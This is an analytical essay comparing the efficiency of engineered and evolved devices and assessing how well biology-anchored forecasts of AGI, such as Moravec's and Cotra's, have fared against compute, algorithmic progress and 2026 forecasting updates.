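| Device | Counterpart | Efficiency in use | Cost to make, in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | kidney | about 1,000 times worse | about 10,000 times higher |
| Artificial heart | heart | 10 to 100 times worse | no figure |
| Solar panel | leaf | about 10 times better | takes 10,000 times as long to repay |
| Light sensor | eye | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse | about a million times higher |
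| Computing chip (V100) | brain | 10 to 100 times worse | 10,000 to 100,000 times higher |

The dialysis estimate is typical of the method. A machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts and a patient needs it for about ten hours a week, so it averages up to about 170 watts. Christiano guessed that kidneys run on half a watt, since they make up about 0.5 percent of the body's mass and the whole body uses about 80 watts. The machine therefore uses roughly 340 times as much power, which he rounded up to 1,000 in his summary.

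To compare the resources needed to make things, he converted prices into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A $15,000 dialysis machine can serve 15 patients, so each patient's share is $1,000, or 20,000 kilowatt-hours. The protein and fat in a kidney contain about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour. The machine therefore takes about 80,000 times as much energy per patient, but he lowered the estimate to 10,000 times because he thought the dialysis industry was unusually wasteful.

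Some of these inputs are doubtful. Kidneys use roughly 7 percent of a resting body's energy, which is closer to 6 watts than to half a watt. With that figure the machine is only about 30 times worse, though it also does only part of a kidney's job. Pricing everything in energy also biases the comparison against engineered devices, because most of a device's price covers wages, research and profit, while the body's side counts only energy. Christiano thought this might favour evolution by up to a factor of ten.

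The gap between engineered and evolved devices doesn't look very consistent from one device to another, though Christiano was struck by how consistent it was. Efficiency in use ranges from ten times better than biology to 10,000 times worse. Cotra restates the pattern as 10 to 1,000 times worse in use and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse to make, which fits the cases a little better. A constant gap would also require engineers to improve everything at the same rate. Christiano estimates that computing became about a thousand times more energy-efficient after 2000, but none of the light sensors he looked at from the five years after 2003 clearly beat one from 2003.

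The choice of cases could bias the comparison in either direction. An artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the original is often useless to a patient, so nobody develops one, and the comparison misses some of biology's biggest advantages. But it also leaves out everything engineers can do that living things can't, such as splitting atoms or reaching orbit.

Even in a single comparison, whether the engineered or the evolved device does better can depend on the measure. Solar panels convert more of the sunlight than leaves do. But a panel costing $1 per watt takes about 4,000 days to produce as much energy as its price would buy, while the fastest-growing water plants double in size in half a day.

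### A butterfly and a jumbo jet

The data on flight are better, but the same problem is even worse there. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines on two measures. The first is distance traveled per unit of energy. The second multiplies that distance by the flier's total mass, so a heavy aircraft scores higher for moving its own weight as well as its cargo. The table gives the middle estimates for seven of the twelve.

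| Flier | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm* (model aeroplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,490 |

On the same amount of energy, a monarch butterfly flies about 170 million times as far as a Boeing 747. But the 747 weighs nearly half a billion times as much, so it is about three times as efficient per kilogram moved. Which is better depends on whether the goal is to move a very light body or several hundred people. Neither measure includes speed, which is a large part of what airline passengers pay for.

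The Wright Flyer, which the *New York Times* had expected to take at least a million years, was about 50 times worse than the albatross on mass times distance. The Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar aircraft, is about 50 times better than the albatross by AI Impacts' figures. But the Zephyr's score is far too high, so it is not evidence that engineers now lead evolution by as much as they once trailed it.

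AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight distance of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full charge of the plane's batteries. But the Zephyr runs "exclusively on solar power", as Mobility Engineering's *Airbus Zephyr S Breaks World Flight Endurance Record During Maiden Flight* reports, and it recharges every day. AI Impacts gives the flight's duration as 26 days, which was the previous record, while the US Army announcement it quotes gives 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the plane emptied its batteries once a night, it used about 62 charges, and its efficiency score falls from 111.7 to about 1.8, below the albatross's 2.2. Counting the energy it used in daylight would lower the score further.

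A single battery charge is the wrong amount of energy to count for the Zephyr, whether or not sunlight is included. One could argue for leaving sunlight out, since AI Impacts doesn't count the wind the albatross soars on, but then the Zephyr used no energy and its score should be infinite.

Before adding the Zephyr to its list in 2022, AI Impacts put the albatross 2 to 8 times ahead of the best machine, the 747, and that still seems the better summary. The correction also changes the comparison of distance per unit of energy. The published figures put the butterfly about 200 times ahead of the Zephyr. Counting 62 charges puts the Zephyr behind the *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of gasoline. The butterfly then leads the best machine by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

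AI Impacts itself calls the study weak evidence. It chose the fliers informally and added several of the planes "for reasons that are now obscure". None of the twelve was built or evolved only to score well on these measures. For example, an albatross also has to catch food and raise chicks.

### Chips and the brain

Christiano assumed that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) a second on 20 watts, or 50 trillion FLOP per joule. By his figures, NVIDIA's V100, the leading AI chip when he wrote, performed about 170 billion FLOP per joule, roughly 300 times fewer. He reduced the gap to between 10 and 100 times, partly because the chip works with more precise numbers than the brain seems to need and because his figure for the brain was on the high side.

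Chips have improved a great deal since. NVIDIA specifies a data centre that runs 40,000 of its 2026 Rubin chips on 100 megawatts. The table compares this data centre with older hardware, still using the estimate of 50 trillion FLOP per joule for the brain. "16-bit" and "8-bit" are the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Christiano thought 8 bits was the closer match to the brain.

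| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Brain's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Celeron desktop processor, 2000 | 25 million | 2 million times |
| V100, 2017 | 170 billion | 300 times |
| Rubin, 2026, 16-bit | 1.6 trillion | 31 times |
| Rubin, 2026, 8-bit | 7 trillion | 7 times |

The Rubin figures are peak speeds that real programs rarely reach. On the other hand, the 100 megawatts power a whole data centre, while the brain's 20 watts exclude the heart and lungs that sustain it. If we count the whole body's 80 watts, the brain's advantage over the 8-bit figure falls below a factor of two.

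A much bigger uncertainty is how much computing the brain does. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives a range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Rubin chips at 8 bits are 14 times as efficient as the brain at the bottom of that range and about 700 times less efficient at the top. So it's fair to say that chips are either approaching the brain's efficiency or have passed it, but we can't tell which.

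The rate at which hardware is improving is clearer than the current size of the gap between engineered and evolved devices. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, implies that a 31-fold gap in energy efficiency would close in about ten years and a sevenfold gap in about six. The gap in manufacturing cost is far wider. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, and at that rate a hundred-thousandfold gap would take about 29 years to close.

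FLOP per joule may not be the best measure either, because a chip that calculates quickly can still spend much of its time waiting for data. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, and nobody has a comparable figure for the brain.

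The brain may not be close to the best that physics allows, either. Yudkowsky argues that it uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for its temperature, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every signal. He contrasts it with ATP synthase, a molecular machine that supplies cells with energy, which is over 1.5 billion years old and may be close to perfectly efficient. On this view, evolution should be hardest to beat at what it has been doing longest, and it has only recently produced large brains. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes and disputes his estimate of the brain's energy use. If Yudkowsky is right, engineers have plenty of room to exceed the brain's efficiency, but they don't have to do so to build AGI.

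### How much efficiency matters

Electricity costs suggest that a large efficiency lead for brains would not be a reason to think AGI is further away, though one writer in a discussion under *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* says it would be. A machine a hundred times less efficient than the brain would draw 2,000 watts. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost 10 cents an hour to run, and one a thousand times less efficient would cost a dollar an hour.

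Hardware costs more than electricity, but it is still affordable. Christiano's figures imply that twenty V100s match the brain's raw computing capacity and cost about $60,000 to make, or about $1.40 an hour over five years of continuous use. Many employers would have bought them in 2018 if the chips could have done everything a person does at a desk, but nobody had the software for that.

Early aircraft were useful well before they were efficient. The Vickers Vimy, which made the first non-stop Atlantic crossing in 1919, was about 13 times less efficient than an albatross, measured by mass times distance per unit of energy. Inefficiency is a serious obstacle mainly when a device has to be small or carry its own energy. The smallest drone Christiano found was 40 millimetres across, while the smallest flying insect was 0.15 millimetres. An AI in a data centre can be larger than a human brain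 and use more energy.

Engineers also tend to solve an easier, or at least different, version of the problem. A dialysis machine works beside the patient for a few hours a week, instead of inside the body for decades like a kidney. Aeroplanes have fixed wings and need runways, and solar panels make electricity but not sugar. Dropping the difficult requirements often makes the device possible. This is more encouraging for building useful AI than for building AGI, which by definition leaves few requirements to drop.

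Living things keep their largest lead in making and repairing themselves. An eye, for example, usually heals from a scratch that would mean replacing a sensor. The enormous gaps come from arranging matter into fine structures, which cells do routinely but engineers need a chip factory to do. Raw materials matter less. The body uses roughly 1 kilowatt-hour per kilogram to build tissue, and industry uses about the same to make simple materials, though plastics and aluminium can take 20.

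This weakness applies to AI's hardware but much less to its software. Cotra compares running a brain to a device's energy use, and a person's years of learning to the device's manufacture. She therefore expects AI to be at a greater disadvantage in training than in running. But developers need to train a model only once and can then copy it onto as many chips as they can get, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning.

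### What a fair sample would need

AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) is a plan for a more systematic study, with no results so far. It lists 32 problems, including swimming, jumping, insulation, adhesives and poisons. For each, AI Impacts wants to know how long engineers took to go from half of evolution's best performance to matching it, and then to doubling it. AI Impacts also wants to know whether progress was smooth around the point where engineers matched evolution, how efficient the first matching designs were, and how closely they resembled the evolved ones.

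Those questions are better than asking who is ahead today, because they concern how quickly engineers catch up and what happens afterwards. To answer them fairly, researchers would have to choose the problems and measures before seeing the results, and include problems that engineers have failed to solve. They would also need to treat free energy such as sunlight and wind consistently, count the resources used to make a device separately from those used to run it, and record the best design at several dates.

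The measures should ideally track abilities that natural selection favoured and engineers tried to improve. Such measures are hard to find because natural selection rarely favours one ability alone and is limited to materials that an organism can gather for itself. Finding one for intelligence is harder still, since there is no agreed way to measure it.

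## How forecasts built on brains and evolution have fared

Nobody can measure intelligence directly, so many forecasters use computation as a proxy. They estimate how much computation a brain does, or how much evolution did, and extend the trend in computing until machines reach the same amount. AGI doesn't exist yet, so we can't score their predicted dates, but we can now check several of the numbers behind those dates, and one was badly wrong.

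### The retina as a measuring stick

Moravec's 1998 estimate starts with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it fairly well, and robot-vision programs were already doing similar work. The retina picks out edges and movements in an image of about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

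1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec concluded that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS, which is 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's specialised chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, which is a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

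Scaling up from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so the brain is only 1,000 times larger if we count neurons instead of volume. That lowers the estimate to 1 million MIPS and, at one doubling a year, makes the forecast date almost seven years earlier. Volume may be the better measure, since wiring takes up a lot of the brain, but we can't tell from the retina alone.

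The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the computing power Moravec estimated was needed to match a human brain. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person could do, so he asked when that much computing power would cost about $1,000. At the 1998 rate of improvement, that would happen in the 2020s.

The hardware Moravec forecast arrived on time. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, or about $900 in 1998 money. It performs roughly 83 trillion operations per second, just short of 10<sup>14</sup>. The card reaches that speed only when it can do many simple calculations at once, so its operations are less flexible than the instructions Moravec counted. Even so, this is an impressive result for a forecast made 24 years earlier.

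But nobody can run AGI on that card. In a comment defending Moravec on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gwern treats cheap hardware as a prerequisite for the research to really begin. Moravec's figure also covers only running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the training and copy the results into every robot. Developers now work in much the same way, but Moravec didn't include the computation for training in his date estimate.

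### What Moravec predicted in 1988

In his essay, Yudkowsky attributes a much worse forecast to Moravec, that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Christiano replied that this was probably a misreading. The likely source is a sentence about hardware. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second and said that, if the trend continued, $10 million supercomputers would reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 personal computers by 2030.

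Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, then found two relevant passages in Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. One predicted that personal computers would match the brain's computing power in 40 years, and the other seemed to predict that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50. So Moravec's 2010 date applied only to the most expensive hardware, and his forecast for AI was about 2038.

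Earlier in the same discussion, Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec may have revised his argument by 1998, after ten years had made his first prediction look less likely. Moravec did raise his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but his date for affordable hardware stayed the same or moved slightly earlier, because computers were improving faster. In 2003 he was still forecasting human-level robots for the late 2030s, so it is too early to tell whether that forecast is right.

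### How much computing a brain does

The most thorough attempt to improve on the retina estimate is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. One of his methods is to count signals. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second. That makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second. If reproducing what each signal does takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the brain would take 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second.

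Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so at body temperature the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10 percent chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup>.

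Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> falls within the range Carlsmith got from counting signals. But that range is very wide for forecasting a date. At Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent more performance per dollar each year, it takes about 23 years to get from the bottom of the range to the top.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work in the best-known forecast of this kind. Her 2020 report estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, a milestone close enough to AGI that most later writers treat the two as the same. She didn't think any single comparison with biology was enough for this estimate, so she used several and gave each a weight.

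| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized model, learning from examples that last seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same, with examples that last hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same, with examples that last months or years | 15% |
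| Genome | a model with about as much information as human DNA, learning from very long examples | 10% |
| Evolution | as much computation as all nervous systems have done since they first evolved | 10% |

The other 10 percent is for the possibility that none of these is right.

The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation a brain performs in its first 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or 32 years. At 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, that is about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, only ten times what it took to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

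The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight, and they depend on the horizon, which is roughly how long a model has to work before it becomes clear whether a change has made it better or worse. The amount of compute is

FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose a model uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second and needs 10<sup>14</sup> examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. If each lasts twelve days (about a million seconds), training takes a million times as much. Cotra had little evidence about which horizon was right, so she gave some weight to all three.

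Secondary accounts disagree about the evolution anchor. Alexander's review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts it at 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, but the figure in Cotra's report is about 10<sup>41</sup>. She took a typical ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second, and assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any time over roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds:

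10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>21</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

This is close to what Shulman and Bostrom's figures imply if simulating a neuron takes only 1 FLOP per second, the lowest value they consider. Their most detailed neuron models would require ten billion times as much computation.

Cotra turned these amounts into dates by projecting the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Her projection combined forecasts of cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. The median of her weighted forecast was about 2052.

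Cotra's model left out the help AI might give to AI research. Tom Davidson added it in 2023, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. According to Kokotajlo, Cotra gave about even odds that 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude more, would be enough for transformative AI with 2020 methods.

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with what had happened since 2020, using data from Epoch AI. Alexander's review applies most of the results to Cotra as well. The two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They were close on budgets and chip prices but ignored longer training runs. They erred most on algorithmic progress, expecting it to make training 1.3 times as efficient each year when the actual figure was about 3.

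The table shows how long twelve orders of magnitude take at each rate, starting in 2020.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original forecast | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| With only raw compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
| With only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| With both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's median was ten years later than the table's first date, mainly because she expected growth to slow, with budgets eventually reaching the limit of what an economy can afford. When Crox put the corrected rates into Davidson's full model, the model gave 2030.

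Cotra got algorithmic progress badly wrong. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image-recognition programs dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to do equally well, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two or three years, because she reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like this one, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative AI.

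A halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold gain each year. If Cotra had used this figure unchanged, the 22 years in the table would have fallen to about 18. Using the real rate of algorithmic progress reduces the 22 years to 13, so her adjustment explains less than half of the error. The rest came from the measurement, because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to gain, while frontier developers still had plenty of room to improve.

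Chess shows the same effect. Christiano described experiments in which a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used, while modern hardware cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. By that test, software contributed much less than hardware. But if the goal is to play as well as the best programs of 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs could hardly be scaled up to that level. A forecaster's estimate of how fast methods are improving can therefore change severalfold depending on the goal chosen.

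The choice of anchors mattered less than one might expect. According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. Averaging several poor guesses may have worked as Cotra intended, or this may have been luck.

### How the objections came out

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even simulating the whole of animal evolution. Moore's law has turned out to matter little, because most of the recent growth came from bigger budgets and better methods. But Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress, which was the part of the model that failed,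 relied on one paper about image recognition. He was right about the broader point that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that her model was overconfident because it used a single number for the rate of progress instead of a range. Later forecasts support him, since Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast made in early 2026. The table shows that dates in the early 2030s would have been much less surprising if she had treated a 3-fold annual gain from better methods as a serious possibility.

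Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant and bring AGI sooner. Alexander thinks no such change had happened by February 2026. The biggest surprise came in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, but he considers this too small to count. Yudkowsky's prediction that AGI would come sooner has held up better than his reason for it.

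Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay stated the disagreement more precisely. Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, suggested that each method works well over a limited range of compute and then stops improving much, but that new methods keep arriving that work at larger scales, so overall performance rises fairly smoothly. If so, Cotra could forecast progress without knowing what the next method would be. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, asked why a smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across completely different methods. No one has a good theoretical answer, but so far the relation has held better than Yudkowsky expected.

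Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast differently. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he said he used the method to bound the date of AGI rather than pinpoint it. If even an inefficient approach to building AGI would probably be affordable by the middle of the century, AGI is unlikely to take much longer than that, and a more efficient approach could bring it sooner.

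Biological anchors seem most useful for setting a latest likely date for AGI, and they have a better record when used this way. A forecast that AGI will probably arrive by the 2050s isn't wrong if it arrives in 2030. But the bound depends on the assumption that today's methods will work with enough compute, which Yudkowsky disputed. A bound is also less useful to somebody deciding what to do in the next five years. Many readers of Cotra's report treated an early date as improbable, which they would have had no reason to do if the report had claimed only to give a latest likely date.

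### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The best-known recent forecasts no longer use biology. The AI Futures Project, a research group, became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. The year 2027 was nearer to the group's single most likely year than to its median forecast, though newspapers often reported it as the median. The median was later because there are many more late dates than early ones to allow for. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several reports that got such details wrong.

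The group keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but estimates the amount required from what AI systems can already do. Its original model used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by the time they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for when an AI could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026. He did so partly because these task lengths were doubling about every four months, faster than he had thought.

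On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They say an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than AGI as defined here.

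The forecasters' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. Simple extrapolations of several other trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these trends is weaker evidence than it seems, because several come from the same company and some depend on its employees' estimates of how much AI helps them.

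Others moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but devotes a section to the many who remain sceptical.

In October, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI predictions. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

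| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
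| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median AI researcher in late 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more optimistic than most. He says one of his mistakes was to treat a rise from 2 to 4 percent as a gain of two points rather than a doubling, which is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent. Moravec and Cotra avoided this mistake by working in doublings or orders of magnitude.

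Forecasts that are still open may also prove too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Todd thought AI was on track to reach six hours by the end of 2026. If task lengths keep doubling every few months, AI will reach eight hours in early 2027.

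### What the misses say about AGI

These results support the view that AGI will also arrive earlier than most people think, but less strongly than the number of misses suggests. All the questions in Todd's table cover the same short period, so one unexpectedly fast stretch could have made every forecast wrong. Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have little visible effect on employment or GDP by now, so progress towards AGI, if judged by the economy, hasn't yet been faster than they expected.

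People can also agree about how AI will score on tests and disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher test scores, but it notes that someone could expect AGI late because they think tests are a poor guide to it. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. His doubt that tests are a good guide to AGI is an important part of his disagreement with Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, so higher scores than expected give him little reason to change his mind.

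Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions may not predict AGI as well. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* makes this point about three groups chosen for predicting current events well. In 2023, one of them, Samotsvety, gave about a 28 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and expected it sooner than it had in 2022. Its members were also selected for their interest in AI, which might make them either better informed or too ready to expect AGI.

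How much compute AGI requires remains the hardest thing to check, and so far we can only rule out low values. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 2021 and a thousand times that amount in about 2024, without producing AGI. By the end of 2026 they would have reached about 10<sup>29</sup> or 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, several orders of magnitude short of 10<sup>35</sup>. AGI could arrive well before training runs reach 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP, or they could pass that level and still lack something AGI needs.

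Faster growth in compute means that an error in the estimated requirement shifts the arrival date by less. If AGI needs a thousand times more compute than expected, the delay is more than five years at Cotra's rate of growth but only about three at the actual rate. At the actual rate, even the evolution anchor's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP would be within reach in about 2038. That assumes spending can keep growing and methods can keep improving this fast for another twelve years, and Cotra had good reason to think that spending can't keep up that pace.

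Forecasts based on measurements of AI instead of biology have the same problem. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any length would be enough.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore tried other measures, including how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. This speed-up is closer to the ability in question, but they still have to decide how large it must be to count as replacing the programmers.

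## Whether AI's gains came in large steps or small ones

Cotra's forecast went wrong mostly because AI methods improved faster than she expected. That improvement may have come from hundreds of small discoveries, which would fit the accumulation view, or mostly from one or two ideas, in which case further progress depends heavily on when somebody finds the next one. Since 2025, researchers have tried to find out which by retraining old and new designs side by side.

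### Counting discoveries in compute

Researchers measure a new method's value by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to do equally well.

Gains multiply, so it is hard to say how much of the total each one supplied. Suppose one change gives an eightfold gain and another a twofold gain, for a sixteenfold total. Starting from 1, the eightfold change adds 7 if it comes first, and the twofold change then adds 8. If the eightfold change comes second, it adds 14 and the twofold change adds 1. Counting doublings, which means using a logarithmic scale, avoids the problem. The eightfold change is three doublings and the twofold change is one, whichever comes first, so their shares are 75 and 25 percent.

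This measure can miss the discoveries that matter most to the breakthrough view. It has no finite value when no amount of compute would let the old method catch up, as with the neural networks of 2006.

The early estimates measured only total gains. The image-recognition study that Cotra relied on found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, or roughly a 22,000-fold gain over the period. The 90 percent interval was wide, from 2 to 22 months, and halving every 22 months would give only about a 60-fold gain in eleven years. The developers who spend the most on compute also tend to have the best methods, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two in historical data. The researcher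 Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this might cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

Even a perfect total wouldn't show whether the 22,000 came from fourteen discoveries worth a doubling each or from one enormous one.

### Taking a language model apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual discoveries behind that progress. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (adjustable connections), replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

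| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the connections | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a newer response function for the artificial neurons | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09-fold |
| Newer schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05-fold |

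None of these changes saved as much as a factor of two, and together they saved less than their separate gains would suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes at once, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a complete Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. The test therefore exaggerates how much the modern engine contributed. At this small scale, all the tested changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, even including the switch to the transformer.

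That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some gains grow with the amount of compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017, at a range of sizes. An LSTM processes text in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can directly access every earlier word in the passage.

They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Some loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. If *C* is the training compute in FLOP, the avoidable part fell along these curves:

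LSTM: 39.7 × *C*<sup>−0.067</sup>

transformer: 86.2 × *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>

The transformer's curve falls more steeply, so its lead grows with compute. Setting the two losses equal gives a lead proportional to *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, where 0.39 is 0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the lead by about 2.4. In the experiments, the lead rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the curves gives about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. Transformers with and without the later improvements had almost parallel curves, so those improvements helped about equally at every size.

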